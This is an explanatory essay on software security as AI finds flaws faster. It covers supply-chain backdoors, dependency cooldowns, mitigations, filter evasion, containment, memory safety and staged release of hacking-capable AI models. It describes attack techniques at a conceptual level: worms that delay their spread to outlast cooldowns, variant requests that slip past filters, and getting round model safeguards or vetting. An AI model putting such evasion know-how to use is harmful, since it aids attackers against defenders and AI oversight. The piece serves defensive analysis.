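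### When the update comes from an attacker

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Spies broke into the system that built Orion and added a backdoor, a hidden way in, before the company signed the program. From March 2020 customers received it as an ordinary update with a valid signature, and about 18,000 of them installed it. The backdoor became public only in December. A valid signature shows that an update came from the company and hasn't been altered since it was signed, but not that the company's own programmers wrote everything in it.

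XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux distributions, was backdoored in 2024 after a long campaign to win its maintainer's trust, according to Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. The attacker became a maintainer and was authorised to publish releases. About five weeks after the first bad release, a Microsoft engineer found the backdoor while investigating slow logins on a test machine. It had mostly reached test versions of Linux, because stable versions adopt new releases slowly. That delay also left users of stable versions exposed to Copy Fail. But a patient attacker can outlast a wait of a few days, and the backdoor might have reached stable versions if it had slowed logins less.

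The attacks on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download packages of code, were much quicker. A worm called Shai-Hulud appeared there in September 2025. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals any passwords and access tokens it can find. If one of them allows publishing to npm, the worm releases infected versions of that developer's packages, which infect other developers. On 19 May 2026, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.

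A variant called ChainDrop hit 444 packages in August. IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports 1,381 malicious versions and *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) reports 2,212, perhaps because the counts ended at different times. Nobody can review releases by hand at that speed, but researchers often find such attacks quickly. In October, they detected a malicious release of a package from the company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after it appeared, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Anyone who had waited an hour to install it would have been safe.

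### Whether to wait one more day

Suppose an administrator can install an update today or tomorrow. Let *a* be the chance that someone breaks in during the extra day through the flaw that the update fixes, and *L* the loss if they do. Let *b* be the chance that the update is bad, *D* the damage a bad update would do, and *s* the share of bad updates that a day's wait would reveal. The share matters because waiting doesn't help with a fault that nobody will have noticed by tomorrow. It is worth waiting if

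*a* × *L* < *b* × *s* × *D*

The left side is the harm from waiting, and the right side is the harm from installing now. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Internet-facing server | Hospital scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a break-in (*L*) | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Chance the update is bad (*b*) | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share a day's wait would reveal (*s*) | 60% | 50% |
| Damage from a bad update (*D*) | $100,000 | $200,000 |
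| **Cost of installing now** | **$300** | **$1,000** |
| Daily chance of a break-in (*a*), slow exploits | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| **Cost of waiting, slow exploits** | **$50** | **$20** |
| Daily chance of a break-in (*a*), fast exploits | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| **Cost of waiting, fast exploits** | **$500** | **$200** |

When exploits are slow to appear, both the server and the scanner should wait for the update. If faster exploits make a break-in ten times as likely, the server should be updated today. The scanner should still wait, because strangers can't reach it over the internet and a failed update could cancel a day of appointments. It should be updated today only if its daily chance of a break-in is above 0.05%. If a worm like WannaCry were spreading through the hospital's network, that chance might be 1%, and waiting a day would cost $20,000 on average.

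The administrator has to repeat the calculation each day, because the obvious faults come to light first. If a second day would reveal only another 5% of bad updates, waiting would be worth $25 for the server but would cost $50, even with slow exploits. The administrator should therefore wait only one day before updating the server.

These sums leave out harm to patients, and administrators can only guess at most of the numbers. The rule still helps them see which number a decision depends on. For an update that fixes no security flaw, *a* is zero, so waiting adds no security risk and any chance of a bad update is a reason to wait.

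### The case for dependency cooldowns

Programmers have started to apply this reasoning to the packages their software depends on. A dependency cooldown stops a tool from adopting a new version until it has been public for a set time. William Woodruff, a software engineer, argued in November 2025 that everyone should use one, according to *21st November 2025* (2025). Eight of the ten attacks he examined could reach victims for less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

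Dependabot, a widely used tool from the code-hosting company GitHub, proposes updates when packages release new versions. Since July 2026 it has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Tanaka and colleagues found that most projects that had turned on a cooldown before then had chosen seven days. Three days looks long enough to avoid the usual attack. The malicious releases that *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days.

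But such figures can include only discovered attacks. GitHub acknowledges in *The case for a cooldown* that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer, or a compromised build system. A three-day wait would not have stopped the SolarWinds or XZ attacks.

Attackers can also adapt to cooldowns. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes a worm that stole some credentials within seconds of installation but, on most developers' own computers, waited 48 to 96 hours before searching more thoroughly. A victim might therefore notice nothing until other people's three-day cooldowns had ended.

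### Who goes first?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that people who wait to update are relying on others to install the bad version and get hacked. The objection is also practical, because if attacks are discovered only when victims notice them, and everyone waits three days, the discoveries will come three days later too and nobody will be safer.

How much this matters depends on who finds the attacks. If security companies scan every new release, they will still find the malicious ones even when everyone else waits. The 11 minutes in the Tensorlake case suggest that this already happens, at least with malware that resembles earlier malware. In July, npm itself began scanning packages before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026).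 *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security company Aikido nevertheless found a known version of the Shai-Hulud worm in four new releases. The registry's scan can therefore miss malware that outside scanners find later, and a cooldown gives those scanners time to look.

The free-rider essay proposes instead that the registry hold every release for some days so that scanners and volunteers can examine it before the public can install it. Debian already does something similar, normally holding a new package for two to ten days before moving it from the "unstable" version of the system to "testing". A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and its operators could let urgent fixes through. However, someone would have to decide which fixes are urgent, and npm handles far more packages than Debian. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are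 unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes another alternative, which would share out the risk of installing a release first.

Registries have also made it harder to publish a malicious version. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a feature that lets maintainers require a person to approve each release before anyone can install it. This would help against attacks like ChainDrop, which began when attackers took over the automated release process for the popular package keyv. However, staged publishing is optional, and an attacker who had won a maintainer's trust, as in the XZ case, could approve the release themselves.

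### The exemption for security fixes

Cooldowns conflict with fast patching if they hold back security fixes. Three days is long enough for an attacker with a capable model to turn a patch into an exploit and use it. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates and proposes them immediately.

The cooldown can exempt only fixes that are identified as security updates. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) explains that Dependabot treats a release as a security update after someone has published an advisory about the flaw. But maintainers often fix security problems without announcing them, according to *Original Sin of npm* (2026). Keeping quiet gives users time to update before attackers hear of the flaw, and a cooldown uses up three days of that time.

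Three days is short compared with how long many projects take to adopt security fixes. The *Fine-Grained Empirical Study* found that, among projects that use Java packages, the median time to adopt a release with a security fix was 110.6 days for those with no sign of using Dependabot, 73.2 days for those with its security updates, and 10.4 days for those that had set it to propose every new version. The last group is probably better run in other ways too, so Dependabot may not account for the whole difference. But a project that adds a three-day cooldown to routine updates would probably still get its fixes much sooner than one that updates only when an advisory appears.

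The exemption also gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious release as a security fix. If they control a maintainer's account, they could announce an invented flaw and present their release as the fix. Any tool that relied on the announcement would skip the wait, and the apparent emergency would discourage people from reading the code first. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes the related point that a cooldown can't distinguish an urgent fix from a compromised release, though Sonatype sells a product that it says can.

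The best protection is for someone other than the publisher to confirm the flaw before the exemption applies. The exemption should also be narrow. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir programming language, lifts the cooldown for a package whenever the installed version has a known flaw, so a malicious release that was just published might qualify along with the real fix. The planned system for the Rust language would instead require the developer to name the exact version to exempt.

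### Signatures and separated keys

Software makers sign updates with a secret key, and each machine checks the signature before installing them. This stops attackers from altering an update on its way or sending one from a fake server. But if the maker keeps the only key on its release server, anyone who breaks into that server can sign whatever they like.

The Update Framework, an open design for update systems, divides signing among several keys. One set signs the updates. Another key, which has to stay online, signs a short-lived statement of which version is the latest, so that an attacker can't keep offering machines an old one. The most powerful keys stay offline, and often several people must act together to use them. Their holders can replace any of the other keys after a theft. Someone who steals only the online key can hide new updates for a while but can't create a fake one.

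Separated keys would not have prevented the CrowdStrike, SolarWinds or XZ incidents, because in each case the people or systems entitled to release the update did so. Checking the publisher's identity would also have failed to stop all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher *A Difference Without a Distinction* identified or inferred, because each attacker used an account that had published the package before.

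### Public logs and reproducible builds

A public release log is a list that anyone can read and add to, but nobody can remove an entry without others noticing. If machines refuse any update that isn't in the log, an attacker can't secretly send a special version to one victim. A maintainer who watches the log will also see any release they didn't make. However, the log only helps if someone checks its entries, and it doesn't show whether a release is safe. It would have recorded the SolarWinds backdoor like any other update.

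A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets a byte-for-byte identical program. Independent builders can then compare their results with the maker's. This is the best defence against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, where the finished program, Orion, contained something that its source code did not. Orion's source code was private, so SolarWinds would have had to let someone else build it. With XZ, part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the project's public code. Building from the release files would have reproduced the backdoor, but comparing them with the public code would have exposed it. Reproducible builds also don't catch honest mistakes in the source code.

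### First groups and automatic rollback

Releasing an update to a small group first is a good way to catch accidental bugs, which usually cause crashes or failed logins, but it is much worse at catching malicious code, because attackers try to avoid causing either. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so monitoring the first group for six hours would have revealed no problems.

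Automatic rollback returns a machine to its previous version if the new one fails. The part that triggers the rollback must not depend on the part that failed, or the machine can get stuck, as happened with CrowdStrike's file. Many Android phones and Chromebooks avoid this by keeping two copies of the system. They install an update on the spare copy, try to start from it, and go back to the old copy if that fails.

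Rollback can't recover passwords that a malicious update has stolen. It also brings back any flaw the update had fixed, so an attacker might want to force a machine back to an older version, and update systems normally refuse to install one. If a security patch crashes some machines, the maker can roll back only those machines, but they will stay exposed until a corrected patch arrives.

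## Protection when no patch can arrive in time

Machines that are waiting for a patch, or have rolled back a faulty one, need other protection in the meantime. Silvanovich wants vendors to assume that attackers will have an exploit almost as soon as a patch comes out, and to plan how they would protect users who haven't installed it. A mitigation is a measure that blocks the use of a flaw without removing it.

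In the exposure model, machines are exposed for an average of 29 days if an exploit is ready at release and the share of unpatched machines halves every 20 days. A mitigation that worked and reached every machine within a day would cut this average to less than a day.

### Switching off the vulnerable part

The quickest mitigation is often to turn off the feature that contains the flaw. In October 2026 Linux developers fixed a flaw in Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several networks at once, such as Wi-Fi and a mobile network. Anthropic says it used the flaw to take full control of servers, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). The stable kernels had the fix by mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat were still preparing theirs on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*.

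Few servers need Multipath TCP, and Linux has a setting that turns it off. But many owners don't know they have it. Debian's kernels enable it by default, and programs written in recent versions of the Go language use it automatically if the kernel allows it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that would accept Multipath TCP connections.

Administrators can also unload some parts of the kernel, called modules. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* describes a flaw whose exploit came out before any fix. It reports that the security company Sysdig then advised people to unload the kernel's file-sharing server if they didn't need it, because the same batch of reports included two more severe flaws there. But administrators can't unload code that is built into the kernel itself, as Help Net Security points out.

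### Levin's kill switch

In May 2026, just after Copy Fail, Sasha Levin, an Nvidia engineer who helps maintain the long-term versions of Linux, proposed a kill switch that would work on built-in code too. An administrator names a kernel function and a value, and the kernel then returns that value to any code that calls the function, without running the function. The switch takes effect immediately and resets when the machine restarts. Levin argued that many recent flaws are in code that only a minority of users need, so most people would lose much less by doing without that code for a day than by running a kernel with a known flaw.

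Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, thought the idea sounded useful but asked why hotpatching wouldn't be enough. Levin replied that somebody has to build and sign a hotpatch for each exact kernel, and distributions have hundreds of variants. Breno Leitao, who works on these problems at Meta, added that a large company may run hundreds of kernel versions. It would need hundreds of hotpatches for one flaw, but could send the same kill-switch command to every machine. Levin's computer runs Debian, which supplies no hotpatches and can take days or weeks to deliver a new kernel.

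Michal Hocko, another kernel developer, asked how administrators would know which functions they could safely disable. In the program that copies a user's name into a space for 64 characters, if the switch makes the copying function report an error, nobody can log in. If it makes the function report success without copying anything, the program uses whatever name was already in that space, which might be someone else's. Levin expects distributions to publish the right command for each flaw, so administrators would still have to wait for that advice, but not for a new kernel.

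The switch could also disable the kernel's own security checks. Paul Moore, who maintains the kernel's framework for them, pointed out that some systems restrict even their administrators, and an easy way to disable any function could undo those restrictions. Levin answered that the switch turns itself off when the kernel is in "lockdown", a mode that limits what administrators can do.

Two other developers in the discussion, Song Liu and Daniel Borkmann, preferred BPF, an existing system for loading small programs into a running kernel. A BPF program can sit at one of the kernel's security checkpoints and examine each request, so in the example it could refuse only names longer than 64 characters. Cloudflare had blocked Copy Fail this way, and Liu argued that the approach avoids breaking other features. But it works only where the kernel already has a suitable checkpoint. Levin predicted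 that developers would endlessly have to add checkpoints after each big flaw, as AI tools moved on to new parts of the kernel.

The news site Techzine reports that Red Hat supports the kill switch, but critics fear that administrators would use it instead of patching. The reset at each restart discourages this, but it also leaves a server that restarts unexpectedly vulnerable again until somebody reapplies the command.

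It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reported in May that the kernel's developers had not merged the proposal. Discussion of Levin's third version ended in early June, and no released kernel is known to include it. Levin has also published an experimental version that works with BPF and is not part of the kernel.

### Switches that the vendor controls

A vendor can apply the mitigation itself so that administrators don't have to. Project Zero's *How to fix a bug in a fix*, from October 2026, describes systems that large vendors use to deal with a few urgent flaws much faster than their normal updates allow. Some vendors had told the team they feared facing a flaw that was already harming users and that they could not patch in time. Project Zero advises them to plan their response before they receive such a report.

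Microsoft has had a system like this for Exchange, its mail server, since 2021. Every hour, a service on the server checks for new mitigations from Microsoft and applies them automatically. A mitigation can stop a vulnerable component or add a rule that blocks certain requests.

### Filter rules, and how attackers get past them

A filter in front of a server can reject requests that look like attacks. Companies such as Cloudflare run filters for many websites, so they can protect all of them within minutes of writing a rule, without changing the servers.

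An engineer can base a rule on the flaw or on a known exploit. In the 64-character name example, a rule based on the flaw would reject any name over 64 characters. A rule based on the exploit might reject only the exact 500-character name from the bug report, and an attacker could get past it by changing one letter.

Even a rule based on the flaw fails if the filter and the program read the same request differently. For example, if the program also accepts compressed names, one could pass the filter's length check and then expand to 500 characters inside the program.

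In late September 2022, the public learned that attackers were using two flaws in Microsoft Exchange. Microsoft quickly issued a rule to block the attacks, and many servers applied it automatically. Within days, researchers showed that a slightly different web address got past the rule, and Microsoft revised it several times. Microsoft released the patch on 8 November, about six weeks after the flaws became public, so Exchange customers depended on imperfect versions of the rule for most of that time.

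Narrow patches have the same weakness. Project Zero judged that more thorough fixes might have prevented a quarter of the zero-day exploits it tracked in 2020, and in some cases attackers had changed only a line or two of an earlier exploit, according to CyberScoop's *Bad patching practices are a breeding ground for zero-day exploits, Google warns*.

AI makes it cheap to try many variants. If a filter blocks 95% of them and an attacker tries *k* different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

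1 − 0.95^*k*

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the filter is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and more than 99% for 100, the number of retries that the PaperCut attacker's tools allowed. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because variants resemble one another and a filter that stops one will probably stop others. A long run of failures also gives the filter's operator time to notice the attacker and block everything they send.

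There is little good evidence of how many break-ins filters prevent. Cloudflare's filter stopped the PaperCut attack on at least one target. Filter companies can count millions of blocked requests, but most of the requests aimed at PHP2Shell, for example, would probably have failed anyway.

Filter rules deployed quickly can break the services they protect, just as quick patches can. In December 2025, while adjusting its filter to catch attacks on the React2Shell flaw, Cloudflare broke websites that accounted for about 28% of the traffic it handles. The outage lasted about 25 minutes.

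### Limiting what a break-in can reach

Filters can't stop someone who already has an account on the machine, because that person's commands never pass through them. Containment limits what an attacker can do after getting in, and defenders can set it up before anyone knows of a particular flaw.

One method is to divide the network. On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an attacker who controls one can reach the other 999 directly. If the owner splits the network into 20 separate groups of 50, the attacker can reach only 49 directly. In practice, the groups have to exchange some data, and an attacker could use any permitted connection to reach another group.

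Another protection is to give each program only the access it needs. Android's audio decoder, for instance, has little access to the rest of the phone, so Project Zero needed a second flaw to take over the Pixel 9. Server owners commonly run programs in containers, which keep programs apart but share a single kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can break the separation. GhostLock, a kernel flaw that had been in Linux since 2011, lets anyone with an account take full control in five seconds. Nebula Security, which discovered it, says its exploit works 97% of the time and can escape from containers, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*. Nebula combined it with a Firefox flaw that gets an attacker out of the browser.

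Virtual machines are a stronger barrier because each has its own kernel, but they can fail too. In October 2026 a researcher showed that a program in a virtual machine could read the memory of the computer hosting it by sending a malformed network packet. He says the flaw, PwnEscape, also lets an attacker change that memory. Linux developers had merged a fix by 14 October, but some distributions were slow to ship it, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*.

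Two barriers still help, but AI may weaken the combination faster than it weakens either one. Suppose attackers have a working exploit for each barrier 20% of the time. If the two are independent, attackers can get through both 4% of the time. If AI triples each figure to 60%, they can get through both 36% of the time, which is nine times as often.

When containment fails, the owner has to rebuild from backups, though these can't undo the theft of data. The shipping company Maersk was nearly unable to rebuild after the 2017 NotPetya attack, which wiped almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. In a 2024 survey of organisations hit by ransomware, the security company Sophos found a median recovery cost of $3 million where attackers had damaged the backups, compared with $375,000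 where they had not. Organisations that protect their backups are probably better defended in other ways too, so the backups may not explain the whole difference.

### Writing code that can't have the flaw

All these measures leave the flaw in place. A more lasting approach is to write software in a way that rules out whole kinds of flaw. Microsoft and Google have each estimated that about 70% of their serious flaws were mistakes in handling memory, such as writing past the end of a reserved space or using memory that the program had already given up. C and C++ allow these mistakes, but memory-safe languages such as Rust mostly prevent them by refusing to compile code that might misuse memory and by checking sizes while the program runs. If a Rust program tried to copy 500 characters into a space for 64, it would report an error or stop. An attacker might still crash the program this way,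 but could not take control of it.

Google has published the best long-term figures, for Android:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |

In 2025 the share fell below 20%. Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in memory-safe languages rather than rewriting old code. It found that new code had 3.4 to 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, because people find and fix flaws as code ages. The total number of memory flaws therefore falls once developers stop adding new ones.

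Google found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release. It put the historical rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. That difference of several thousand times can hardly be explained by attackers and researchers having had much longer to search the C and C++ code.

The argument for leaving old code alone is weaker now that AI can search it cheaply for flaws. The GhostLock flaw went unnoticed for 15 years, and Copy Fail for nearly nine. If AI finds most of the remaining flaws and maintainers fix them, old code will be safer than before, but attackers can search it in the meantime.

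### What it would cost to translate old code

Programs that convert C to Rust line by line have existed for years. Their output relies heavily on Rust's "unsafe" mode, which switches off some of the language's checks, so most of the original flaws remain. Translating C well requires working out things the code doesn't state, such as how long each piece of data is and which part of the program must free it. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which began in 2024, aims to automate this and produce Rust as good as a skilled programmer's.

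In early 2026 the founder of Ladybird, a new web browser, used AI agents to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust. This produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks, and he estimated that the work would have taken him months by hand. He guided the agents closely and required the new code to produce exactly the same output as the old. That was practical because the project already had tens of thousands of tests, far more than many old C libraries have.

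In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed a "Great Refactor" that would use AI to secure 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030 by translating them into another programming language, at a cost of about $100 million. If a programmer can carefully check 1,000 translated lines a day, checking them all would take about 450 years of work and, at $200,000 a year, cost about $90 million. The budget is therefore realistic only if machines do most of the checking. The maintainers must also be willing to look after a program in a language they may not know, and many already lack the time to review AI-written patches of a few lines.

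Translating code into Rust also leaves many kinds of flaw in place. Techzine describes Copy Fail as a logic bug, and a faithful translation would copy the faulty logic. Rust would not have prevented the SQL injection in Drupal or eMudhra's guessable keys either. A shop's website written in any language can fail to check that an order belongs to the customer asking to see it. By contrast, PwnEscape makes the kernel read 60 bytes from a 28-byte packet, which a size check would catch.

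### Hardware protections for the code that remains

Some newer processors make memory flaws in C code harder to exploit. When a function finishes, the processor jumps back to an address stored in memory, and an attacker who can overwrite that address can redirect the program. The newer processors keep a second, protected copy of these addresses, called a shadow stack, and stop the program if the two copies differ.

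Memory tagging can catch more kinds of error. The processor gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags, and code can use the block only through a pointer (a stored address) with the same tag. A pointer that strays into the wrong block has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so the processor catches about 94% of such errors. If an attack needs three such errors, only about one attempt in 4,000 will go undetected, unless the attacker can learn the tags first.

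Such protections can fall short, as Project Zero found with the Pixel 10. The phone adds a cryptographic signature to each return address to protect it. This removed a piece of code that the team's Pixel 9 exploit had relied on, but Project Zero found a substitute "after a bit of trial and error". The second stage of the attack did not need to tamper with a return address because, as Hackaday describes, a driver let programs write to the kernel's memory. These protections also come only with new hardware, so they do not help someone with a ten-year-old machine.

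### Supermarket freezers at 50°C

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. Freezers normally run a short defrosting cycle to melt ice. The attackers made it run continuously, with target temperatures of up to 50°C, and by morning some shops had to throw away all their fresh food. Two shops in Alsace lost about €270,000 between them, and the Paris prosecutor received reports of fires, according to KultureGeek's *Des frigos à 50 degrés* (2026).

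The AFP news agency counted 150 to 200 affected Intermarché shops and nearly 100 affected U cooperative shops, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026). Journal de l'Économie's *Cyberattaque sur les systèmes frigorifiques* (2026) gives 300 for Intermarché's parent group alone.

The controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss. Most were old models that Danfoss no longer patches, according to Alliancy's *Des frigos réglés à 50 °C dans des centaines de supermarchés* (2026). Others were a newer model that Danfoss still supported, but their owners hadn't installed the updates. Journal de l'Économie blames a flaw that CISA had described in May 2025, but Techniques de l'Ingénieur says no public evidence shows how the attackers got in. If some controllers still had default passwords, the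 attackers may not have needed a flaw.

According to Buzzarena's *Des pirates font monter les frigos de supermarchés* (2026), attackers had already hit Danfoss equipment in 16 Russian and 40 Israeli supermarkets in 2022, and Danfoss said the Israeli shops had lacked a proper firewall or VPN (an encrypted connection that only authorised people can use). A night after the main attack, someone also struck another maker's equipment, Dixell's, at a Leclerc shop in southern France, according to Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*.

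Danfoss and its customers are now strengthening their networks and disconnecting controllers from the open internet. Shops connected them so that technicians could respond to alarms at night without driving there. A VPN still allows this remote access, but it protects the controller only while the VPN is secure and nobody reconnects the controller directly. Owners also have to deal with any intruder who is already inside. France's cybersecurity agency warned that a factory reset alone would not make a controller safe.

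Owners can replace a controller with one that still receives patches, though someone then has to install those patches. Makers can also patch old models. *Frostbyte10 Bugs Put Thousands of Refrigerators At Major Grocery Chains At Risk*, a news item reposted by erek, reports that in 2025 Copeland fixed ten flaws in its refrigeration controllers, including a model at the end of its supported life. Copeland still encouraged owners of that model to buy the newer one.

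For most shops, isolating a controller is a better first step than replacing it. Suppose an attack would cost a shop €200,000 and an exposed controller has a 5% chance of one each year, for an expected loss of €10,000 a year. If a firewall and VPN cost €2,000 and cut the chance to 0.5%, they save €9,000 a year. A new €20,000 controller could then save at most another €1,000 a year, so it would take at least 20 years to pay for itself, and its maker would probably have stopped supporting it by then. These figures are invented, apart from the size of the loss, but isolation will usually be much cheaper than replacement and remove most of the risk.

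A separate thermostat that nobody can adjust over the network, and that cuts the heater's power above a safe temperature, would add protection whatever happens to the controller's software. But a home router has to be connected to the internet to be useful, so if its maker will never fix a serious flaw, the owner can only replace it.

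## How long a new model should be withheld from the public

A mitigation protects people from a known flaw, but a new AI model can find thousands of unknown ones. Its developer decides who gets to look for them first. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have less to do, because they only need to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders must find the flaw and get a fix onto every machine. The developer can withhold the model from the public to give defenders a head start, which is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one.

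A head start also helps defenders after a patch comes out, because Mythos Preview turned far more patches into working exploits than Anthropic's public models could. Flaws that are easier to exploit remain dangerous, though, since the PaperCut attacker succeeded with a model from DeepSeek.

### Fifty partners, then two hundred

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave the model to nearly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon, Broadcom and Microsoft, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. New partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

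At first the partners' agreements kept their findings confidential. The partners had asked for this, partly to avoid becoming targets, according to Techzine's *Anthropic staat partners toe bevindingen Mythos te delen*. In May Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners could share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they disclosed flaws responsibly. The change matters because the same flaw often exists in products whose makers have no access to the model.

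In early June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to use Mythos, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. It promised to give the public similar capabilities once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

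That same month Anthropic tried a different arrangement, releasing a model called Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and giving vetted users a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Most people, who want a model for tasks unrelated to hacking, no longer had to wait for defenders to finish their work. But the arrangement protects software only as long as attackers can't get round the safeguards or pass the vetting.

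OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra in September. It had rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its own scale. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full capabilities. Everyone else gets a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

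### What the US government gets

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government access to a new model before anyone else outside the company. The director of the NSA uses secret tests to decide which models are capable enough to qualify. This access can last for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The government can also help choose those partners.

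The order sets no minimum delay before a public release. Its 30-day period comes before partners get access, and the developer decides how long they then have the model before the public does. The order also prohibits using these provisions to require a licence. TechTarget points out that participation may not feel voluntary to companies that want federal contracts.

Earlier agreements gave a government agency access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, those agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

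The order also sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can avoid duplicating one another's searches for flaws, confirm the flaws they find and decide which patches to distribute first. It tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the restricted models where appropriate. Access to a model would do little for a small hospital with no staff to use it, so the clearinghouse could be more useful than the 30 days.

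### An 87-day test

A developer can check whether a delay is long enough with a simple comparison:

head start > time to find + time to fix + time to deliver + time to install

Defenders' head start ends when the developer releases the model or when attackers get an equally capable one elsewhere, whichever comes first. If attackers will have an equally capable model in four months, withholding this one for a year gives defenders a four-month head start.

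Suppose defenders need 30 days to find the flaws and 14 days to fix them, which was Anthropic's average fix time for severe flaws in May. Suppose also that software makers ship each fix the day they finish it, and that users take 43 days to install it, the median in Verizon's data. The total is 87 days, which matches Moody's median for patching exploited flaws only by coincidence. Defenders who received a model on 7 April would be done by 3 July.

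Each of these figures is optimistic. Project Glasswing's partners found many flaws in their first month, but Anthropic's own scans of open-source code were still finding thousands in November. The 14-day figure excludes flaws that nobody has fixed. Shipping fixes immediately is also unrealistic, since a finished Windows fix waits about 15 days on average for the next monthly release. Adding that wait brings the total to 102 days.

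The 43-day figure is probably the most misleading, because Verizon measured how quickly organisations fixed flaws that attackers were already using. A head start is for fixing flaws before anyone attacks them, and organisations are slower when they see no attacks. Moody's put the median time to fix flaws with no known exploitation at 107 days. If 107 days replaces 43, and delivery still involves no wait, the test requires 151 days.

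### Why typical times don't add up

Adding up the typical time for each step underestimates the total, even when each typical time is accurate. A step that usually takes 14 days can finish at most 14 days early, but it can finish 100 days late. Over several steps, the long delays outweigh the time saved by early finishes.

The exposure model can show the size of this effect. Suppose the number of flaws that defenders have not yet found halves every 30 days. Suppose also that fixing flaws and installing the fixes follow the same pattern, with half-lives of 14 and 43 days. The chance that a given machine has the fix for a given flaw is then only 37% on day 87. It reaches 50% on about day 109 and 90% on about day 230.

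The calculation treats the three steps as independent, but a neglected product may be slow at all of them, which would make the worst cases slower. It also assumes that someone eventually fixes every flaw and every machine eventually gets every fix. That isn't true of old routers, so no delay would be long enough to protect everything.

### GLM-5.3 arrives

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own computers and alter it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held the parameters back for two weeks to test its safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, while selected security partners used it under controlled conditions. Z.ai released the parameters in late August,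 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

In early June, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models of this class with fewer restrictions within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3 was released less than three months later. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and that similarly capable models "have now arrived".

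Their main evidence is a test of exploits for V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in four, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous version, failed them all (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

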